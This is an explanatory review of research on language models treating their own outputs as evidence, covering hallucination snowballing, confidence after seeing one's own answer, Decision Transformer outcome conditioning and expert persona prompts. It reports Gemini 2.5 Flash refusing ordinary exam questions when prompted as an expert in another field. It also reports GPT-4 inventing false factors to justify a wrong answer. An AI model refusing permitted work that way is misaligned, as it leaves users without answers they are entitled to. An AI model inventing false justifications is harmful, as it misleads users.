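Douglas and colleagues give an example closer to everyday use. A user asks a model about a research paper, and the model doesn't know who wrote it, so it guesses "Maxwell". Its context then contains a statement that Maxwell is the author, and the model may add details that fit.

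Language models have good reasons to rely on some of their own words. If a model writing a story names the heroine Anna, then she is called Anna, because the text of a story determines its facts. A model that has just worked out that 17 × 23 = 391 is also right to use 391 in the next line, because the answer followed from numbers already in the context and the model didn't have to guess a hidden fact. Self-delusion concerns only words that report something the model had no way to find out.

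The damage also depends on how much the context already reveals about $\theta$. If the user attaches the scan and the model can read it, the probability of heart disease may be 99% before the model writes its diagnosis, so multiplying the odds by 19 hardly changes it. The effect disappears if the expert had no private information, because $P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)$ is the same for every $\theta$. For these reasons, Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in many practical domains, but they expect large errors when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't gather more.

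Ordinary web text should also weaken the effect. Many of its writers were guessing, and some later admitted it, so a bare assertion is weaker evidence to a good predictor of such text. But an expert persona shifts weight from those writers to people who knew what they were talking about.

The error can also outlast the conversation. If a model's guesses end up on the web and a later model trains on them, the later model learns them as if knowledgeable people had written them. Ortega and colleagues warn that this kind of retraining only confirms the delusions.

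### Do language models do this?

The derivation describes an ideal predictor of expert records. Showing that a real language model makes the same error is harder, because a model can stick to a false statement for other reasons. People usually defend the answers they give, so a model may defend its answer because doing so makes the text coherent. A weak model may also copy whatever words occur most often in its context. A model is self-deluded only if it assigns a higher probability to the statement being true after writing it. To detect this, an experimenter has to measure the model's confidence in the statement with and without the model's own words in its context.

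Some research uses the word "delusion" for a different problem. In *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, it means a factual error that a model holds with high certainty. A model can make such an error in the first words of its answer, before it has any output of its own to treat as evidence.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known early evidence that a model's false statements can lead to more false statements. The study put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, asking whether certain numbers were prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before any visible work. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. Whenever they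 were wrong, they went on to justify the answer. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors. When Zhang and colleagues put the false claims back to the same model in a new session, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 identified 87%.

Self-delusion would look like this, because a number that isn't prime has factors, and a model that takes its own "No" as evidence should expect to find some. However, Zhang and colleagues checked each claim only in a session where GPT-4 could not see the "No", so we can't tell whether the "No" had raised GPT-4's probability that 13 divides 9677 or had only made a pair of factors the natural thing to write next. They favour the second explanation, arguing that training teaches models to continue a text consistently.

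Most of these questions also involved no hidden fact. The models went wrong mainly because they committed to an answer before working it out. When the prompt told them to think step by step, their error rates fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. But the snowballing continued, and about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that the model could recognise as false when shown the claim separately.

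The single-author preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) measured the same thing in long answers that each make many factual claims. In the Qwen3 family of open models, a false claim was 1.08 times as likely after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models snowball faster is true only in relative terms. The rate of false claims after a true one fell from 74% to 29% between these models, so the rate after a false one must have fallen too, from about 80% to about 50%.

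One of Chakrabarti's measurements fits self-delusion quite well. When a model begins a false claim, its uncertainty about the next word jumps, then halves within one token (a word or piece of a word). Its disagreement with a stronger model takes three to five tokens to halve, so the model becomes confident again while its predictions still differ from the stronger model's. But as Chakrabarti notes, the next few words of a fluent sentence are easy to predict whether or not the sentence is true.

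Neighbouring false claims may also be linked simply because some parts of a subject are more obscure than others. Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed true and false claims, which controls for the difficulty of the whole topic but not for a difficult stretch within it. He also intervened during generation, at points where the model and a stronger model diverged, by reducing the weight of words on which their disagreement was unusual. This cut later false claims by 35% to 74% across six models. The result shows that those points affect what follows, but it can't establish that the model was treating its own words as evidence, because the correction brought in outside information from the stronger model's probabilities.

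### Confidence in one's own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and recorded the probability it gave each. Then they asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". The second prompt also mentioned another model, which agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out. The experimenters made up both this adviser and its answers.

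Across all conditions, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The cases where the adviser's answer was blank are the most useful to compare, because only Gemma's own answer could have influenced it. When that answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence almost exactly matched an ideal Bayesian reasoner's. When it was visible, Gemma never changed its answer, and its confidence was too high by 0.21 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing its own answer gave it no new information about the city, so its confidence should have stayed the same.

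Kumaran and colleagues then tested two other explanations for the effect. The first was that the model simply copies its earlier answer. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it was not just copying. The second explanation was that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. To test this, they invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model didn't need its stored knowledge. The effect remained, and the model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

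In a final control, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma changed its mind 33.2% of the time when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. This result doesn't fit well with a simple account of self-delusion. A pure sequence predictor treats its own words as if a knowledgeable person had written them, so it should give another writer's answer at least as much weight. A second model's answer is also better evidence, since it might reflect information Gemma lacks. Yet Gemma gave the answer extra weight only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

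Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency, like the one psychologists have found in people. They also suggest that the visible answer stands in for the evidence that led to it, which is very close to self-delusion. Their experiment is the best evidence here that a language model's own output can raise its confidence in a fact without good reason, but the effect seems to depend on authorship rather than come from the general error in the formula. GPT-4o and o1-preview, OpenAI models from 2024, also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible.

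Gemma and GPT-4o also gave way too easily when the adviser disagreed. Gemma lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have when its first answer was hidden, and about twice as much as it should have when the answer was visible. Ortega and colleagues open their report with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps announcing cheeseburgers no matter how often the customer says the order was tacos. Gemma would be more likely to make the opposite mistake and accept a correction too readily. So in a real conversation, a user's objection may undo a self-delusion, but it may also lead the model to abandon a correct answer.

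### Repeating past actions

The bandit example suggests another symptom, which is that an agent keeps choosing an action because it has chosen it before, even when the reward is poor. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a bandit with ten buttons. They gave each model a history of earlier choices and rewards in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model chose it only 14% of the time.

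The small model behaved much like Ortega and colleagues' deluded imitator. But Schmied and colleagues generated the histories with a random policy, so the past choices weren't the models' own, and nobody asked the models which button was best. The effect of size also counts against self-delusion. A better predictor of experts should infer more from an expert's repeated choice, yet the larger model mostly ignored the repetition. Schmied and colleagues compare the effect to the "copycat" habit of robots trained by imitation, and copying seems the better explanation.

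The larger model instead settled on the most rewarding button it had tried so far and left others untested. The two larger models tried only about 65% of the ten buttons in 50 rounds, even when they reasoned in writing first. This is poor exploration, but it still responds to the rewards, whereas a deluded agent can become more likely to repeat an action after a loss.

Schmied and colleagues also found that the models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even when it was, they made the greedy choice in 64% of cases. So a model's repeated action isn't a reliable sign of what it believes.

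### Recognising one's own words

A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it distinguishes them from words written by others. The theory assumes that a pure predictor doesn't make this distinction, and work from 2026 supports that assumption for base models but not for assistants.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave language models answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by other models. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next word and high when it spreads it over many. All five post-trained models had their lowest entropy on their own text. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. In OLMo-3, an open model released at several stages of training, the gap was essentially absent in the base model and appeared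 when the developers began training it on an assistant's replies. At that stage the gap appeared only for text in the assistant's turn, but after later stages it also appeared for text elsewhere.

Post-training therefore gives a model some of what it needs to discount its own guesses, but the model may not discount them. G. and Lindsey measured greater certainty about the next word after the model's own words. A model that mistook its guesses for knowledge would show this, but so would a model that had already settled on what to write, without making any error about the world. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models tend to settle on a topic before the first word of an answer. They caution that they used simple prompts and models well behind the current frontier.

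They also asked Llama directly whether someone else had written the start of its answer, and it often answered correctly. For instance, if it was asked to think of a food and the answer began with haggis, the model tended to report that the opening wasn't its own. It mostly stopped reporting this when the experimenters replaced its stored representation of the question with one from a question about haggis. The model was apparently comparing the text with what it had planned to write. That comparison can detect someone else's words, but it doesn't flag the model's own guesses, since those match the plan.

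Newer models can also recognise text they didn't write, though not reliably. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took models' replies to harmless questions, such as whether they would choose indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text that contradicted the models' usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the type, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. Across eight models, how often a model noticed the insertions was almost uncorrelated with how often it returned to its usual preference (r = 0.08). A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models noticed the insertions, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual preference. So even when a model can tell who wrote a passage, it may not use that knowledge to decide how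 much to rely on the passage.

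## Does asking for a successful outcome work better than naming an expert?

A persona prompt helps only if the training data contain a suitable expert and the label identifies that expert. With outcome conditioning, the user asks for a result instead and doesn't need to know who the experts are. This works well when the recorded actions determined the result. When luck or hidden information determined it, the model copies the actions of lucky or well-informed people without having their luck or information.

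The standard example is the Decision Transformer of 2021. Its training records list states, actions and, before each action, the total reward the player went on to collect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how it runs. The user picks a target, say 100 points, and the model predicts an action from the target and the current state. A program carries out the action. If the action earns 10 points, the program lowers the target to 90, adds the new state to the context and runs the model again.

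The original abstract claimed that the system "simply outputs the optimal actions", as Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, points out. Bayes' rule gives a more modest description. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write $\beta(a \mid s)$ for how often people in the records took action $a$ in state $s$, and $g$ for the target. A perfectly trained model then chooses $a$ with probability

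$$P(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

The model starts from what people usually did and scales the probability of each action up or down according to how often the target result followed it, $P(g \mid s, a)$. An action that nobody took keeps a probability of zero. This term describes what happened when the people in the records took the action, which may differ from what happens when the model takes it.

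### Choosing a goal is also an action

Ortega and colleagues point out that a user who chooses a goal is acting, so the goal should be treated the same way as the model's own actions. In their setting, a hidden fact $\theta$ is followed by an action, an observation and a final result that depends partly on $\theta$. Seeing the result therefore tells an observer something about $\theta$. A model that conditions on a result the user merely wants also changes its probabilities for $\theta$, even though writing down that result provides no evidence about it.

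In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a stock trader with a private feed made a profit every day, so asking for a profit rules nothing out. The model still guesses whether to buy or sell and predicts a profit either way.

The false news about $\theta$ is easier to see when the records include failures. Suppose that prices rise on 30% of days and that the traders have no feed but are optimistic, so they buy on 90% of days and sell on the rest. They profit by buying before a rise on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of days and by selling before a fall on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of days. Prices therefore rose on 27/34, or 79%, of the profitable days. A model that conditions on a profit assigns a 79% chance to a rise, although nobody has learned anything about the next day's price.

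The model then buys on 79% of days and makes a profit on 38%. That is slightly better than the 34% it achieves when it copies the optimists without being asked for a profit, but selling every day would make a profit on 70% of days. The model still predicts a profit every time.

### Luck that looks like skill

The optimists had no special knowledge on their profitable days, so the model was copying people who had been lucky. This can lower its average earnings when a rare success pays a lot. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.5. Only gamblers receive 10, so a model with a target of 10 always gambles, even if 99% of the people in its records played safe. With a target of 1, it would always play safe and earn twice as much on average.

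Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested a game in which even a modest target misleads the model. The records contain three actions in equal numbers. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third is also a losing gamble. Among the records that end with a payoff of 1, two-thirds come from the safe action and one-third from the second action. A perfectly trained model with a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average payoff is

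$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

In the experiment, the Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02. Conservative Q-learning, a method that estimates the average payoff of each action, earned the maximum of 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the Decision Transformer's best score was 0.57 and conservative Q-learning's was 0.70. Giving the transformer all 5 million recorded frames instead of 5% of them made no difference. (For a third game, Connect Four, the paper gives the transformer's best average as 0.8 in a table and as no more than 0.2 in the text, so that result is unclear.)

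Earlier tests had mostly failed to reveal the problem because, as Paster and colleagues note, the usual benchmarks were simulated robots and Atari games, which involve little randomness.

They also proved which goals a model of this kind can reliably reach. Knowing that a run reached the goal must not help predict how the environment responded to the player's actions. "The player chose the safe action" meets this condition, but "The player won 10" doesn't, because it reveals how the gamble turned out.

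Their own method, ESPER, builds goals that pass the test. It sorts the recorded runs into groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict the next state. It then replaces each run's return with its group's average and trains the model on those averages. The user can now ask for a way of playing that earns 1 on average, rather than a game that happened to end with 1. ESPER scored 1 on the gambling game and 0.81 on 2048.

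Averaging removes the effect of luck but not the bias from hidden information. The trader with the private feed profited from every purchase, so the average profit from buying in those records is as misleading as the profit from a single day. To correct the average, ESPER would need records of people who bought without the feed.

### What a target needs

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when a target leads to good play, assuming unlimited data and a perfectly trained model. They require three things:

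- The target is a return that the recorded players actually achieved from the starting state, with probability at least $\alpha$.
- The environment is nearly deterministic. Its response to an action differs from the usual one with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- The program lowers the target by exactly the reward received at each step.

In a task with $H$ steps that each pay at most 1, the model's average return then falls short of the target by no more than

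$$\epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2$$

Without randomness, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model achieves its target return exactly. Asking for the best possible return then produces the best possible play, if the records contain it. But a little randomness can make the guarantee useless when the target is rare, because a rare return is more likely to be a fluke. With $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.01 and a single step, the bound is 1.02, which is more than the maximum reward.

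In one of their examples, no target makes the model play optimally. With $\epsilon$ again set to 0.01, action A succeeds 99% of the time, but the people in the records chose it only 1% of the time. Action B succeeds 1% of the time, and they chose it the other 99%. Successes therefore came equally often from A and B, so a model that conditions on success picks each half the time and succeeds in 50% of cases. That is much worse than always choosing A, but much better than the people in the records, who succeeded in about 2% of cases.

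Russo proved that some improvement of this kind is guaranteed. If the outcome is simply success or failure, exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. Let $V$ be the old success rate from some state and $V_+$ the new one, and let $\mathrm{Var}(Q)$ measure how much the success rates of the available actions vary, weighted by how often people took them. Then

$$\frac{V_+ - V}{V} \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V^2}$$

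The gain from conditioning on success can be tiny when the actions have similar success rates. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the improvement from always choosing the better action.

Russo's proof assumes that the model sees whatever the people in the records based their actions on. Without that assumption, asking for success can lower the success rate. Suppose half the records come from traders with a private feed, who always profit, and half from savers, who profit on 90% of days. A model that copies both groups equally but can't see the feed trades half the time, with a 50% chance of profit, and saves the other half, so it profits on 70% of days. If the user asks for a profit, the model copies the traders slightly more often, because slightly more of the profitable records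 are theirs, and its success rate drops to 69%.

The loss can be much larger. In the poisoned-doors game, unlocked doors hide a reward of 2 or a loss of 2. Suppose the records come from the all-knowing expert and from careful players who open the locked door for a reward of 1. If asked for a reward of 2, the model imitates the expert without having the expert's information, and loses 0.67 on average with four doors. It would earn 1 if asked for a reward of 1, because it would then imitate the careful players.

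When rewards come in different sizes, the user also has to decide how much counts as success. Russo considers 100 slot-machine arms. Ninety-nine pay 0.5 on average, with many payoffs close to 0 or 1, and the last reliably pays about 0.9. Raising the threshold for success helps at first, because the reliable arm passes it more often than the others. But if the threshold is too high, the volatile arms pass it more often, and conditioning on success does worse than picking arms at random. So the user has to know roughly what good play can achieve before setting the threshold.

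A target for the total return has another weakness, even when luck plays no part. If one recorded player opens well and finishes badly, and another opens badly and finishes well, no total in the records corresponds to a good opening followed by a good finish. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by resetting the target at each step to the highest remaining return that any recorded run achieved from the current state. This outperformed the Decision Transformer in simulated navigation and robot tasks. But it doesn't correct for luck, since the highest recorded return for the gamble described above is still 10.

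Specifying a target may not be worth the trouble when a task can only succeed or fail. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) deleted the poor runs from the data and trained an ordinary network to imitate the rest. On robot tasks with sparse rewards, this did at least as well as the Decision Transformer.

### Planning for someone else's later moves

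Asking for success can produce a poor choice even when the model has all the information the recorded players had. The model chooses its current action as if the average player in the training data would make the later moves, although the model will make them itself, and make them better. Douglas and colleagues call this problem predictor-policy incoherence.

They demonstrate it with a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds pay 1 for certain. Any sequence that starts with a heart pays 1 with probability one half. A sequence that starts with a diamond and later includes a heart pays nothing. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

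Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Half of them start with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to play two more. Half start with a heart, and half of those get the reward. The average reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{8}$$

Only 1/8 of all players both started with a diamond and got the reward, so among the successful players the share who started with a diamond is

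$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{reward}) = \frac{1/8}{3/8} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Asking for the reward lowers the probability that the model starts with a diamond, the best first card, from 1/2 to 1/3. This happens because random players who start with a diamond usually fail to play two more. But when the model starts with a diamond, it always plays two more, because every successful player who started that way did so. Its expected reward is therefore 1 after a diamond and only 1/2 after a heart.

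The model still gets a higher average reward than the random players did, because it never follows a good start with a bad choice. Its average is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Naming an expert would work better here if some records came from a labelled player who always chose diamonds, because a prompt with that label would get the full reward of 1.

The same thing can happen in chess. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if the player follows it with several precise moves. Amateurs who try it mostly lose, so a model trained on amateur games and prompted with "White won" will tend to avoid the sacrifice, even if it could find the follow-up moves. Adding that White is a grandmaster should help, because the model then predicts the moves of a player who can follow up the sacrifice.

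Brandfonbrener and colleagues had earlier found a similar case in a deterministic task. The player's first action leads either to a place where each step can earn 1 point or to one where each step can earn only half a point. But the recorded players make the right move only 10% of the time in the better place, compared with 50% in the worse one. In a task of $H$ steps, any whole-number target below $H/2$ makes the model favour the worse place. With a target of 3 points, for example, it favours the worse place by about 16 to 1. Only targets above $H/2$ favour the better place, and the records contain such a return with a probability of at most $10^{-H/2}$, or one run in ten billion for a task of 20 steps.

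### Retraining on successful runs

If the problem is that the model expects someone else's later moves, one remedy is to train it on its own. Douglas and colleagues have the model play, keep only the successful runs, train on them and repeat. In the card game, after the first request for the reward, every start with a diamond succeeds and half the starts with a heart do. Each further round therefore doubles the odds of starting with a diamond:

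| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on the reward | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |

Retraining also helps in the example where A succeeds 99% of the time and B 1%. Conditioning on success once gave even odds between A and B, but if the model then trains on its own successes, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of A.

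Douglas and colleagues prove a general theorem about this procedure. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Each round replaces the current policy with its own version conditioned on success:

$$\pi_k(a \mid s) = P_{\pi_{k-1}}(a \mid s, R = 1)$$

The theorem states that these policies converge to an optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_k) = 0$$

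$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The theorem assumes a fixed number of steps, finitely many states and actions, a single starting state and a yes-or-no reward that depends only on the last state and action. The model must have access to the full state and condition exactly, which would take unlimited data. The starting policy must give every action a nonzero probability in every state.

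The proof describes the limit in terms of the best fixed sequences of actions, which is wrong for games where the best move depends on earlier chance events. The conclusion that play becomes optimal still holds. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) prove by a different method that the expected reward approaches its maximum, and they also cover rewards received along the way. Štrupl and colleagues proved a closely related result in 2022.

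In Brun and Sun's version, the starting policy can leave out some actions, and repeated conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only the remaining ones. For example, a simulated doctor who learned only from colleagues who had seen the scan would still never order the test, no matter how many rounds of retraining followed.

The process can also be slow. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For longer tasks with discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, Brun and Sun proved only that this number grows no faster than $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $p$ can be arbitrarily large. Standard planning methods, which calculate what each action is worth if good actions follow, need on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds for these tasks too, but they require a model of the environment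 or estimates of those values. Success conditioning requires only a record of which runs succeeded.

These guarantees apply to a single fixed definition of success. Some systems instead train for many goals at once and label each run with whatever goal it reached. A run that aimed at one goal but reached another then becomes a demonstration of how to reach the second. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) proved that repeated training of this kind finds optimal behaviour in deterministic environments. Under some further conditions, it stays close to optimal with only a little randomness. In an environment with more randomness, they found that a tiny change in the environment's probabilities could change the success rate abruptly.

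### The tic-tac-toe experiment

To test retraining in practice, Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning, had it play 10,000 games against an opponent that moved at random, and trained it further on those games. They ran this cycle twice and repeated the whole experiment four times. A win scored 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. They measured incoherence as the divergence between the model's moves with and without the request to win.

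| Model | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not asked to win | 0.573 | 0.333 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| After one retraining | 0.725 | 0.328 | 0.103 | 0.030 |
| After two | 0.768 | 0.318 | 0.115 | 0.030 |
| Asked to win | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.480 | 6.063 |
| After one retraining | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.048 | 5.195 |
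| After two | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.625 | 5.678 |

Asking the model to win helped immediately. Retraining helped further, with nearly all of that gain coming in the first round. Retraining did not improve the model's score as second player when it was not asked to win, which may be because it always moved first in the retraining games.

When the model was asked to win, its incoherence fell after the first retraining and then rose again, and for the first player it ended higher than it started. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that incoherence disappears in the limit. Incoherence can also rise before it falls in the card game. If a player who already knows to continue with diamonds starts with a diamond at odds of 1 to 8, incoherence at the first card rises from 0.03 to 0.06 over the next two rounds before it begins to fall.

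The rise in scores is weak evidence that retraining made the model plan around its own later moves. The original training set contained every possible game once, but a random opponent doesn't produce all games equally often. Short games, for example, are much more common in real play than in that set. The retraining games therefore also taught the model how its opponent played, which alone could have raised its scores.

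## What do expert personas change in current language models?

Naming an expert in a prompt rarely makes a language model more accurate on factual questions, though it often changes the style of the answer. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) asked four families of models 2,410 factual questions and found no improvement over a prompt without a persona. Even so, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended expert personas to their users, as Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Playing Pretend*.

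Basil and colleagues tested persona prompts on six models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro. Some prompts described a world-class expert in the subject of the question, and others an expert in a neighbouring or unrelated subject. Three more described a layperson, a young child and "a 4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese". Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, because a model's answers to a hard question often vary between attempts.

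On the science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas produced no significant gain in five of the six models. All five expert personas helped the sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineering expert added 8.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain. It often refused to answer when the prompt named an expert in the wrong field, on average in about 11 of the 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

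The personas with little knowledge hurt accuracy more. All three lowered o4-mini's score on the science questions, and the toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. But the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the science questions by 9.8 points. That may be chance, since the experiment included several dozen comparisons.

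Some evidence is more favorable. In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best: with a fairly specific expert, it improved on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none. With very narrow experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on 11%.

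Llama's gains may come partly from how Luz de Araujo and colleagues chose the experts. Another language model read each question and named a suitable specialist, such as an expert in real analysis, a branch of mathematics. Naming the specialist partly identified the kind of problem for Llama, which typing "You are an expert" in front of every question does not do.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried personas that should make no difference, such as a first name or a favourite colour. In the worst cases, these lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. Their measure uses the worst result in each group of names or colours, so it overstates the typical effect. Still, if adding "You are a mathematician" changes accuracy, the reference to mathematics may not be the cause.

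### What the personas did change

Expert personas have more effect on answers to open-ended questions. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt produced them. The table compares no persona, a generic expert, and a detailed expert role that a program picked to suit the question.

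| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No persona | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 |
| Generic expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 |
| Selected expert role | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 |

The answers with a selected role were longer and had more technical terms and caveats. The grader rated them as deeper but harder to read, and no more accurate. A reader who judged the model's knowledge by its vocabulary would probably have thought the persona had increased it. The answers with a role did slightly better overall on requests for advice, where caution is useful, and worse on requests for an explanation.

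*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a bigger loss of accuracy. In its main comparison, accuracy on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a label of a few words such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. The paper uses "alignment" to mean things such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests. A long prompt describing a safety monitor raised the share of jailbreak attempts that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

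These averages hide large differences between models. Hu and colleagues compared a persona matched to each subject with the average over all twelve of their personas, most of which had nothing to do with the question:

| Model | MMLU, default prompt | Matched persona | Average of all personas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
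| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Llama's fall of 22 points is little evidence about the effect of expertise. The average persona lowered accuracy almost as much as the matched one, and just removing the model's default system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) lowered it by 4 points. The worst result was in the social sciences, where Llama went from 77.3% to 21.8%. Hu and colleagues had no expert for those subjects and used a description of a helpful assistant instead. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the prompt can't simply have made the model lose some knowledge of social science. It must have disrupted the choice of letter in some other way, perhaps by making the model choose one letter more often regardless of the question.

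Hu and colleagues' scoring method makes this kind of disturbance more likely. A program compared the probabilities the models gave to the letters A, B, C and D. Because the models didn't write out an answer, they couldn't correct a wrong initial guess by reasoning through the question.

But the damage also appeared in written answers. Without a persona, Mistral correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With the mathematician persona, it counted "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" below 3, when there is only one. Matched personas lowered its average score for written answers from 8.74 to 7.16 out of 10. Scores fell even in creative writing and role-play, where a reader of the paper's title would expect a gain.

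### Personas that forecast

Forecasting is closer than exam questions to the problem of hidden information, because the outcomes lie beyond the model's training data, whereas exam answers could be in it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, at least several months after the models' training data ended. One prompt described the model as a superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The prompts contained no news.

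Schoenegger and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The four models in the first experiment averaged between 0.208 and 0.227 across all prompts, and a short superforecaster persona improved the score by 0.001. In a second experiment with six models, a longer superforecaster persona improved it by 0.002. Neither change was statistically significant.

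The short persona did make the forecasts bolder, moving them an average of 17.1 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. We would expect this if the model were imitating someone better informed, but asking it to reason step by step had the same effect, so the persona may only have made it reason for longer.

Describing what superforecasters do may work slightly better than naming one. A prompt that asked how often similar events had happened improved the score by 0.011, and one that asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur improved it by 0.014. Both gains were significant in a simple analysis but not in the main one, which allowed for differences between questions and models. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made their scores clearly worse, by 0.030.

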